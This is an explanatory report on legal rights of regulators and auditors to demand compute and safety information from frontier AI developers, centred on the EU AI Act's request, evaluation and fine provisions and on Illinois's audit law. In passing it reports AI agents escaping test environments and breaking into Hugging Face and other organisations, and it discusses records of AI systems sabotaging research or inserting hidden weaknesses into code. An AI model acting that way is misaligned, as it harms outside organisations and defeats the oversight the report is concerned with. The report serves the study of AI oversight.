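# Mandatory Disclosure of Compute and Safety Information to AI Regulators and Auditors

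## What regulators and auditors ask for, and what an enforceable right adds

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty on AI companies to hand over information they would otherwise keep private. The duty falls mainly on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually identify them by how much computing they use in training, and some add a revenue test. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" for roughly the same class of models. Outsiders can learn only so much about the dangers of such a model by using it. Much of the evidence stays inside the company, including how much computing went into the model, the results of safety tests and what went wrong along the way.

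Should regulators and outside auditors have an enforceable right to that evidence, or should they keep relying on what developers choose to share? If they have that right, does a company break the law by refusing to answer, even if nobody has shown that its models harmed anyone? How does anyone decide which of a company's records are relevant to a request?

Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* covers a June 2024 open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The employees wrote that AI companies knew a good deal about the risks of their systems that the public did not, yet had "only weak obligations" to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. American states have since added duties. *United States*, Tam's survey of the new rules, lists a Californian act in force since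 January 2026 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, a New York act that takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028. A duty to publish or report does not by itself give regulators or auditors a right to ask for information.

### Compute records

Compute is the computing work used to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), chip-hours or money. Compute records are a developer's accounts of how much compute it used, when, on which hardware and for what purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a working inventory of these records: allocation logs, training run records, access controls, hardware configurations, and a reconciliation of the compute a company declared with the compute its machines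 logged.

Compute records matter for safety partly because several laws use training compute to decide which models are subject to duties, and partly because the records can reveal a model that nobody has mentioned. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to check for such models, called compute accounting. A data centre operator declares what its chips did, a checker verifies the declarations by re-running samples of the work, and the two then compare the verified total with everything the chips could have done in the period. If too little capacity remains for a large undeclared training run, there probably was none. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, however, so an operator might honestly declare 10^25 FLOP for a run in which the hardware performed 1.5 × 10^25. A discrepancy of that size is a reason to ask further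 questions, but it does not prove concealment.

The method also fails if the record covers only part of what the company did. Training begins with a long phase on a large body of text, followed by fine-tuning on selected examples and then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The company also conducts experiments and tests, and some runs fail. It then runs the finished model for customers and for its own staff, who may use a version that the public never sees. If the developer rents clusters rather than using its own, the cloud provider holds some of the records too.

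Two published accounts show how much a compute figure depends on its scope. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the hours that its graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which AI training mostly runs) spent on each stage of the released model. The entries add up to about 53,000 GPU-hours, including 763 for reinforcement learning. The account says it leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches, so the total shows what it took to produce this model but is a poor guide to what the developer did with its chips that year. *Thomson* (2026), which follows the hardware-based method in the EU's guidelines, uses a broader scope. It counts as part of training a separate bank of 32 GPUs that ran a scoring language model in each reinforcement learning stage. A developer with a narrower definition of "training" could have left those chips out without reporting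 a false number.

### Safety information

Safety information is non-public evidence about a model's dangers and safeguards. It includes the results of evaluations (tests of whether a model can, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack), risk assessments, incident logs, measures that protect a model against theft, and records of who decided what. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors interview staff and see board minutes, approval emails, escalation threads and signed statements by management.

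In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort such material by how close it is to events. Structural information consists of policies and organisation charts, while procedural information consists of internal reports and the designs of safety controls. Operational information includes incident records, test outputs and interviews, and technical information includes evaluations, system logs and code. They designed these categories for internal audit, a unit within the company that reports to its board, but the categories work equally well for an outsider. A policy document shows what the company meant to do, but an outsider needs the incident records and logs to find out whether anyone did it, and a company will be least willing to hand those over.

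Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies keep a record of incidents in which an AI system tries to subvert the company's own research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or slipping a hidden weakness into code. The company would write down what the system attempted and when, on which task and with how much autonomy, how the attempt was discovered, how serious it was or could have been, and why it happened, including whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. They rate the sensitivity of these records as moderate to high, since publication could expose particular vulnerabilities and damage confidence in the company's products. They rate the results of tests for misaligned behaviour as less sensitive, because several companies already publish them, and records of how far AI systems shape major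 decisions as more sensitive. They suggest confidential reporting to governments for incidents and for the division of compute between activities, perhaps only as totals for the whole industry. Whether safety information is too sensitive to share therefore depends on the item and on who would receive it.

### How information reaches outsiders

Publication is the simplest route. But because everyone can read a published safety framework, the company will leave out whatever would help an attacker or a competitor.

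Scheduled reports go to an agency on a fixed date or after a defined event. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups the duties that have appeared in regulation and proposals into four types: notice to the government before a frontier training run, information about physical security and cybersecurity, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud computing jobs, and the results of safety tests. The agency receives only the information that legislators thought to require in advance. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, no mandatory report followed under California's law. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) attribute this to the statute's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which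 centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

A regulator or auditor that wants to know something specific can ask the company for it. Lawyers call the formal version a request for information, which states what information is wanted, for what purpose and by when. The AI Act lets the European Commission make such requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A regulator can question a company without any special power, but the power matters when the company would rather not reply.

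Direct access means outsiders query the model themselves, inspect its internal workings, read logs at the source or talk to staff. Documents cannot always replace this access, because some facts about a model are not written down. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers hid an objective in a model and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its training data found the objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

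In their own experiments, the value of deeper access depended on what the audit was testing. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the size of each auditor, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model's internals it could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing the internals when the task was to estimate whether a classifier treated two groups alike. Seeing the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. In two of the three tasks, the audited models were small classifiers built for the purpose, so the results don't establish how much access an audit of a frontier model needs. They do suggest that regulators and auditors should identify the claim they want to test before deciding what access to demand.

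The law fixes the contents of publications and scheduled reports beforehand, so nobody has to ask for them. Regulators and auditors who demand information or request access depend on the developer's consent unless they have an enforceable right. American government testing has relied on consent. According to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI systems, operates through voluntary agreements with developers. Developers can also refuse testing. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

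### Regulators and auditors

A regulator is a public body whose powers come from statute. It can make demands of a company without the company's consent, and it can impose a penalty or ask a court to do so. An auditor is an independent outside body that checks a developer's claims or its compliance with the law. The developer usually hires the auditor, who sees what the contract allows or what any applicable statute guarantees.

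Brundage and colleagues describe current assessments as governed by bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and under which developers can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A contract that Reuters saw in 2026 supports the point about publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, its wording can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it does not seek approval over the full text of a report but does redact confidential information.

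In December 2026, the signatories of a voluntary White House AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The commitments that CNA lists set deadlines for auditors, board reviews and internal controls, but do not specify which records an auditor may open.

If a company turns an auditor away, the auditor's only recourse is its report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without good reason, as financial auditors do under their professional standards. An adverse report affects the company only if a customer, insurer or regulator acts on it. They still prefer private auditors to direct government audits, because they think private firms can pay specialists better and grow faster, and that spreading authority makes politically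 motivated investigations less likely. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they may have an interest in this conclusion, but the point about salaries is hard to dispute.

Even a well-paid specialist may learn little with limited access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and the auditor accepts the company's statements largely at face value. Such an audit cannot detect an undisclosed training run. An audit at the third level could detect a major one, given good compute accounting and continuous monitoring, but Brundage and colleagues think this level is very difficult to achieve today.

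### The parts of an information right

An information right is a legal power to demand records or access from a developer, who must comply or face a legal consequence. The right has several parts, and a flaw in any one of them can make it ineffective, even if it looks strong as written.

| Part | What the law has to settle | Where trouble starts |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | An agency, a court, or an auditor with statutory rights | An auditor may have to go through the agency, or rely on a contract |
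| Purpose | The reasons that justify a demand | A vague purpose makes almost any record relevant |
| Items | Documents only, or also models, systems and staff | The company may hold the answer in no existing document |
| Deadline | The time to answer, and who may extend it | A late answer about a model already in use may be worthless |
| Protection for secrets | Who may read the material, where, and what they may pass on | A trade secret may be the very fact that bears on the risk |
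| Review | Who hears an objection, and whether the company must answer meanwhile | Slow review rewards objecting to everything |
| Penalty | What silence, delay or a false answer costs | A small fine may cost less than disclosure |

Suppose an agency asks a developer for the chip-hours used in each run over six months, on both owned and rented clusters. The company provides the figures for its released models but withholds those for discarded runs, which it calls irrelevant. Whether it is right depends on why the agency asked. The discarded runs may add little if the agency wants to know whether one released model crossed a legal threshold, but they are the first thing to check if it is looking for undeclared models. The legal standard for settling such disputes is a relevance test, which is whether the information is connected closely enough to the purpose of the request, so it cannot be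 applied unless that purpose is stated.

A company may refuse even a proper request. Under some laws, the agency could then act only after proving harm or some other breach, and the evidence for that may be in the records the company withheld. If refusal is itself a violation, the agency only has to show that the company withheld validly requested information, whatever that information contains. One objection is that a company with a perfectly safe model could then pay a penalty over paperwork. The strength of that objection depends largely on what counts as a valid request and on whether the company can contest a request before paying the penalty.

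A company's real reason for refusing a request is often secrecy, but it can sometimes grant restricted access instead. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a small team reads sensitive files in an isolated environment and stays out of any decision in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. They also propose that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that disputes over the scope or burden of a request go to quick, independent mediation.

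Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides what information is relevant, what is secret and when to answer. If the regulator or auditor has an enforceable right, the developer can still argue these points, but someone else decides them by applying a legal standard. The answer may still be incomplete or false, so the agency will need some way to check it.

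## The European Union's information requests under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, an enforceable right to information about frontier models and ways to check the answers. The Commission works through a department called the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties of "providers", the Act's term for companies that develop general-purpose AI models and put them on the market.

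Before that date, the Commission depended on what companies offered. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI had volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, its spokesman avoided the question. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

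### From dialogue to fine

In the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, Article 91 deals with requests for information, Article 92 with model evaluations, Article 93 with corrective measures and Article 101 with fines.

The AI Office may discuss its concerns with the provider in a structured dialogue before making a formal demand, but these articles do not entitle the provider to this dialogue.

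The Commission can then request the documentation that the Act obliges the provider to keep, and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Read naturally, "necessary" limits only the additional information, so a provider could not withhold its standard documentation by arguing that the Commission does not need it. Article 91 does not define the word, though EU courts have interpreted it in competition cases. Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider "shall supply" the information. Its lawyers may do so on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

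Only the Commission can make these requests. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send one if the panel needs the information for its tasks. Businesses that build another company's model into their products can complain to the AI Office, and a well-supported complaint may lead to a request, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. None of these provisions gives an auditor hired by the developer a right to records.

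If the answers are insufficient to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, even if it has not requested information first. A request for access must state its purpose, the reasons for it, and the fines for failing to provide access.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a provider comply with its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. A provider that blocked the evaluation could therefore delay those measures, which is a good reason to penalise the denial of access itself. If the provider offers during a dialogue to reduce the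 risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and close the matter.

Article 101 does penalise the denial of access separately, and it treats requests for information the same way. The Commission can fine a provider that:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93; or
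- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

Failure to comply with a request is a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission could fine a company that didn't respond without proving that its model was dangerous, that anyone suffered harm or that the company broke another rule. As with every other ground, the Commission would still have to find that the company acted "intentionally or negligently". A company that read a request and ignored it would find this hard to deny, but one whose cloud supplier had deleted the relevant logs before the request arrived might have a good defence.

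The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The actual amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so harm may still affect the fine for not answering. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company fails to comply, but it expressly grants only the power to fine. Once a company has paid a single fine, it is under less pressure to hand over the records than it would be with periodic payments, although the Commission could presumably repeat the request and fine a second refusal.

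### The documentation that providers must already hold

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, most of them in Article 55. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notifying the Commission, assessing and mitigating risks, and reporting incidents among these duties.

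An annex to the Act specifies what the technical documentation must contain. According to the text in Prighter's *Annex XI*, a provider must record the computational resources used to train the model (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time and other relevant details of the training. It must also record the known or estimated energy consumption, which it may estimate from the compute if it has no direct measurement. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must add a detailed description of its evaluation strategies and their results.

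The compute entry helps determine which duties apply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A provider whose model falls just below that threshold avoids the extra duties unless the Commission designates the model on other grounds, so the provider has a reason to count training compute narrowly.

The EU's Joint Research Centre has published studies of how to measure and verify the compute used to train a model. Its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* presents a hardware-based method, which starts from the chips used and how long they ran, and a parameter-based method, which starts from the size of the model. A common rule of thumb for the parameter-based estimate is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the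 training text, and then by six, to get the total number of operations.

Suppose a provider trained a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just under the threshold. But if the training run used 8,000 chips for 40 days, and each averaged 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the total is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over it. The difference might come from operations that the chips repeated to save memory, or from a training stage that the provider left out. The Commission would need the records of the run to find out which. Annex XI does not mention such records, but the Commission could reasonably call them necessary additional information, because it cannot assess compliance without knowing which duties apply.

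The Commission would find it harder to obtain records of everything else a developer did with its chips. The entry in Annex XI covers the training of one model, but not unrelated experiments or the running of models for the company's own staff. Article 91 likewise refers to the provider of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", which suggests that a request should relate to a model the Commission can identify. The research centre's studies also discuss how to verify undeclared training runs. If the Commission wanted a company's complete compute accounts to look for such runs, it would have to explain how the accounts bear on compliance. This would be much easier if it had a specific reason to suspect an unnotified model.

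### Access to models and protection of secrets

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the practical rules for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers took effect.

When the Commission wants access to a model, it adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to run the tests. The access must suit the objectives of the evaluation. It can include the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and evaluators may be able to inspect and change the state of the system while they test it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and is not limited to that. The provider must also remove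 any constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

In the hidden-objective exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, the successful team had the weights and the training data, which shows why an evaluator might want so much access. The regulation's list of possible types of access does not name training data, but it is open-ended.

The Commission can also require the provider to disable logs that would record what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A provider that could read the test questions might prepare the model for them or start work on its defence. But access logs also help a company detect theft, and model weights are among a frontier developer's most valuable assets. Because the Commission can have logs disabled only as far as the evaluation requires, the provider could dispute which logs have to be off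 and for how long.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf, which is the only way an outside evaluator can get compulsory access to a frontier model in the EU. In judging independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. That seems sensible, since AI companies have hired many of the people who know how to test these models, but the Commission may therefore rely on evaluators who hope to work for the industry again. A provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

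The rules do not list secrecy as a reason to withhold information from the Commission, but they restrict what happens to the information afterwards. Experts must keep it confidential and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment. In formal proceedings, the Commission can require a company to identify its business secrets, justify each claim document by document and supply a redacted version. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it must tell the company and give it a week to object before deciding.

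A company facing a fine may need to see documents that contain someone else's secrets. For example, the case against a developer may depend on records from its cloud supplier. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted records under strict terms, perhaps only at the Commission's premises, but its employees cannot. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside lawyers and experts if the likely harm to the cloud supplier outweighs the document's importance for the defence.

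Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The Commission sets deadlines for information requests case by case, and the 21-day minimum does not apply to them. A provider that needs more time must ask for it, with reasons, before the deadline passes. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

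These rules give a provider no separate procedure for contesting a request before the deadline. A provider that considers a request excessive can tell the AI Office, but if the two cannot agree, the provider may have to refuse and defend itself when the Commission proposes a fine. It can argue its case before paying anything, but it risks a large fine if it is wrong.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be evidence that appears, on a first assessment, to show an infringement, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A provider's failure to answer an information request would not by itself establish that risk.

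A provider gains little by stalling, because the five-year period for imposing a fine restarts whenever the Commission sends a request for information or even an invitation to a structured dialogue. The total limit is normally ten years, plus any time the case spends before the Court.

### The first requests

The Commission began with a small team. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, reported that 37 officials worked in the unit that oversees the most advanced models. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was taking on 38 additional people, some of whom may already be included in Politico's figure. The Commission also launched a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could help a team this small because an employee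 may know what a company's official answer left out.

The Commission sent its first formal requests in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models and 29 August was a Saturday. The Commission may instead have sent the requests in batches.

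Mondaq describes two sets of information requests. One concerned safety and covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in the AI Office's voluntary, informal talks on compliance. They had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules and supply the missing summaries.

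Mätzler, who had found the AI Office very cooperative until then, infers from the requests that the office now expects providers to have prepared. On this reading, providers should already have checked whether their models count as general-purpose models or pose systemic risk, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. They should also have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments for meeting the Act's requirements, or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

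Accounts conflict on whether these requests were about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that links the requests to the incidents. According to that report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin notes that her outlet had not verified the report. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* also describes a request about the incidents.

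Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the initial requests asked the largest companies about their safeguards, their use of external experts and how they monitored their models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Specific questions about the incidents followed on Friday 6 November and went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* instead reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission approached both companies about the breaches in October. Virkkunen's account is the best available because she spoke on the record about her own department's work. However, the August questions were also related to the breaches, since according to Constantin they covered whether models run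 in environments that they cannot break out of.

In November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the reports did not give an overall picture. The Commission had learnt of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

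Any right to request information is limited by what companies record. A company that keeps no adequate record of its agents' actions can answer a request honestly and still leave the regulator without a reliable count. The Commission could then fine the company for poor monitoring, if that breached the Act, but penalties for failing to answer requests would not produce the missing records.

The companies had answered the first safety requests by the time Virkkunen spoke. Her statement did not cover the 30 or more companies in the copyright group. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November, 18 days after the questions about the incidents.

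By early December 2026 there were no reports of a refusal, and the Commission had neither opened formal proceedings nor imposed a fine. Since October some news outlets had been referring to an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

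The threat of fines may have contributed to these replies, but other factors could also explain them. The Commission's talks with Anthropic in May were inconclusive, but it was then seeking access to a model, a much larger request than written answers. The incidents had since embarrassed both companies, and if Euronews is right, they were already sharing documents before the formal requests. No company has yet tested the Act's penalty by failing to reply.

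### Can a company ignore a "simple request"?

According to Mätzler, the August requests were titled "Simple request for information". The title matters because, elsewhere in the Act, recipients may ignore a simple request.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, added Article 75a, which lets the AI Office seek information "by simple request or by decision" (Council of the EU, 2026). In a simple request, the AI Office must tell the company that it does not have to reply, but that any reply must be correct and not misleading. In a decision, it must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information and the company's right to have the Court of Justice review the decision.

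Article 75a applies only to certain AI systems (finished products such as chatbots). It covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Requests about the models themselves fall under Article 91, which does not distinguish between simple requests and decisions. It obliges the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 lists failure to comply as a ground for a fine. The Mondaq briefing also concludes that a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system but risks a fine if it ignores an Article 91 request about a model.

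As worded, the Act lets the Commission fine a provider for ignoring an Article 91 request, whatever the request is called. Article 91 is the natural basis for the August requests, because they went to providers of general-purpose models and concerned their duties as such. The legal basis stated in each request would show whether it was made under that article.

A provider that did not reply could argue that it had misunderstood its position and so had not acted intentionally or negligently. It could point out that the Commission chose a title that means "voluntary" elsewhere in the Act, and that Article 91 requires a warning only about fines for wrong or incomplete answers, whereas Article 92 expressly requires one about fines for failing to give access. This would be a weak defence for a large company with specialist lawyers, since Article 101 is clear, but it might reduce the fine. The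 Commission could avoid the argument by changing the title and stating in each request that silence can also lead to a fine.

A developer that sells a chatbot based on its own model can fall under both sets of rules, and the AI Office has some stronger powers over the chatbot. The Office can order the company to preserve documents. It can also inspect the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company obstructs it. Articles 91 to 93 contain no equivalent powers for models, so the Commission depends more on the developer's answers when it investigates the underlying model.

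### Models still in testing

The summer's incidents happened during tests, and the Act contains exemptions for research and development before a product reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover models in testing at all. The Act's general structure gives them some support, because the opening article of the amended text describes rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

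A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

Affecting a market is not the same as placing a product on it. A company normally places a model on the market by supplying it to someone, and nobody supplied anything to Hugging Face. Still, the exemption exists to protect research, and it would be odd if it also covered an attack on another company's live systems just because the attack began as a test.

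According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could instead be treated as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. This argument does not depend on showing that an escaped agent amounts to a product launch. It is strongest if the agent ran on a model that was already on sale, because the company would then find it hard to claim an exemption for work before release. If the model had never been released, the company could reply that its duties for that model had not yet begun.

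The dispute affects the Commission's right to information as well as any fine for the incidents. Article 91 allows the Commission to request additional information only if that information is needed to assess compliance with the Act. A company could argue that the Commission has no right to ask about a test outside the Act's scope, because the test has no bearing on compliance.

That argument probably goes too far. If a developer uses the same security team and similar isolation methods for its released and unreleased models, a breakout during a test would be evidence about the security of the released models, even if the test itself broke no rule. The Commission also cannot tell whether an incident spread beyond the test environment, or reached Europe, without the facts. A request limited to those points could be valid even if the Commission later had to accept that the exemption applied.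 Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have refused to answer on this ground, so the issue may first reach the Court through a fine for the incidents themselves.

Hungary has proposed that oversight begin before a model's release. 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports on an informal discussion paper from October 2026 that would create a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The experts could join during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a model they considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister responsible, argues that developers' voluntary commitments are not enough. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, relaying Politico, describes the proposal as requiring independent evaluators to be present in frontier laboratories.

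Ministers discussed AI safety in Brussels on 1 December. According to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, the French minister wanted Europe to play an important part in shaping AI safety rules, and her Estonian colleague called for a global understanding of new risks such as autonomous weapons. Germany's digital minister said Europe needed to catch up in building advanced models. These remarks were not a decision on the Hungarian plan.

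A resident team could notice problems that an agency sending letters from Brussels would not have known to ask about. It might also have seen a breakout as it happened, instead of reading about it in the press. But OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and even the AI Office's power to inspect premises stops at the EU's borders. The EU would need the companies' consent, an agreement with the United States, or a rule that made the team's presence a condition of selling in Europe. The power to stop development would require a separate justification, since it goes well beyond a right to information.

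## Illinois, California and New York: audits and reports under state law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The Act will soon require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give that auditor a right to see their records. An auditor hired by a developer has no such right under the EU's AI Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but neither requires an audit. Illinois officials have weaker rights than the auditor, and it is unclear whether a developer can be fined for turning the auditor away.

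### Which developers need an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A general-purpose model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 3 × 10^25 in later reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

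The audit duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered. Because the threshold is based on revenue rather than funding, a start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could train an equally powerful model without needing an audit. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

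The Act uses compute to decide which models it covers, but it does not require developers to publish or report a compute figure. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the languages supported and the intended uses. In that report, large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

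The auditor may therefore be the only outsider able to check whether a model stayed below the threshold. Large developers must have a safety framework that applies to all their frontier models, and an auditor cannot confirm that it does without knowing which models those are, so it is hard for a developer to argue that the compute records of a large training run are outside the scope of the audit. The developer would have a better argument for withholding records of small, unrelated experiments, which add nothing to any model's total compute. But the auditor might still need those records to rule out a large, undeclared model that the company uses internally.

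### What the auditor may see

Section 10(d) entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. This standard is presumably a little easier to satisfy than the EU's "necessary".

The developer cannot withhold a file from the auditor on the grounds that it is secret, but it can restrict how the auditor handles the file to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can require the auditor to read the file on the developer's premises, forbid copying, limit note-taking and impose a duty of confidentiality.

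These restrictions could still weaken an audit. Someone checking millions of log entries needs to run software on them, which would be hard to do in a reading room without making copies. The Act also requires the audit to follow generally accepted auditing standards. In financial auditing, such standards require auditors to document the evidence for their conclusions, so an auditor could argue that a complete ban on notes makes a proper audit impossible. The Act does not settle which rule would prevail.

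The scope of the word "materials" is also uncertain. It plainly covers documents and probably covers logs, test results and code, but the Act does not mention interviews with staff or access to the model itself. Yet the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority, which seems hard to judge without interviews. An auditor might also need to query a model to check whether a safeguard promised in the framework works. An auditor would be wise to secure access to both staff and the model in its contract.

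The Illinois audit covers compliance with section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and audits. The duty to report incidents to the state is in section 15. The auditor can examine how the company handled critical safety incidents, because the company must follow its framework, and the framework must cover how it identifies and responds to them. It is less clear whether the auditor must also check that the company reported every incident to the state. A provision on equivalent federal laws refers to audits of incident reporting as though the Illinois audit already covered that reporting, so legislators may have meant to include it.

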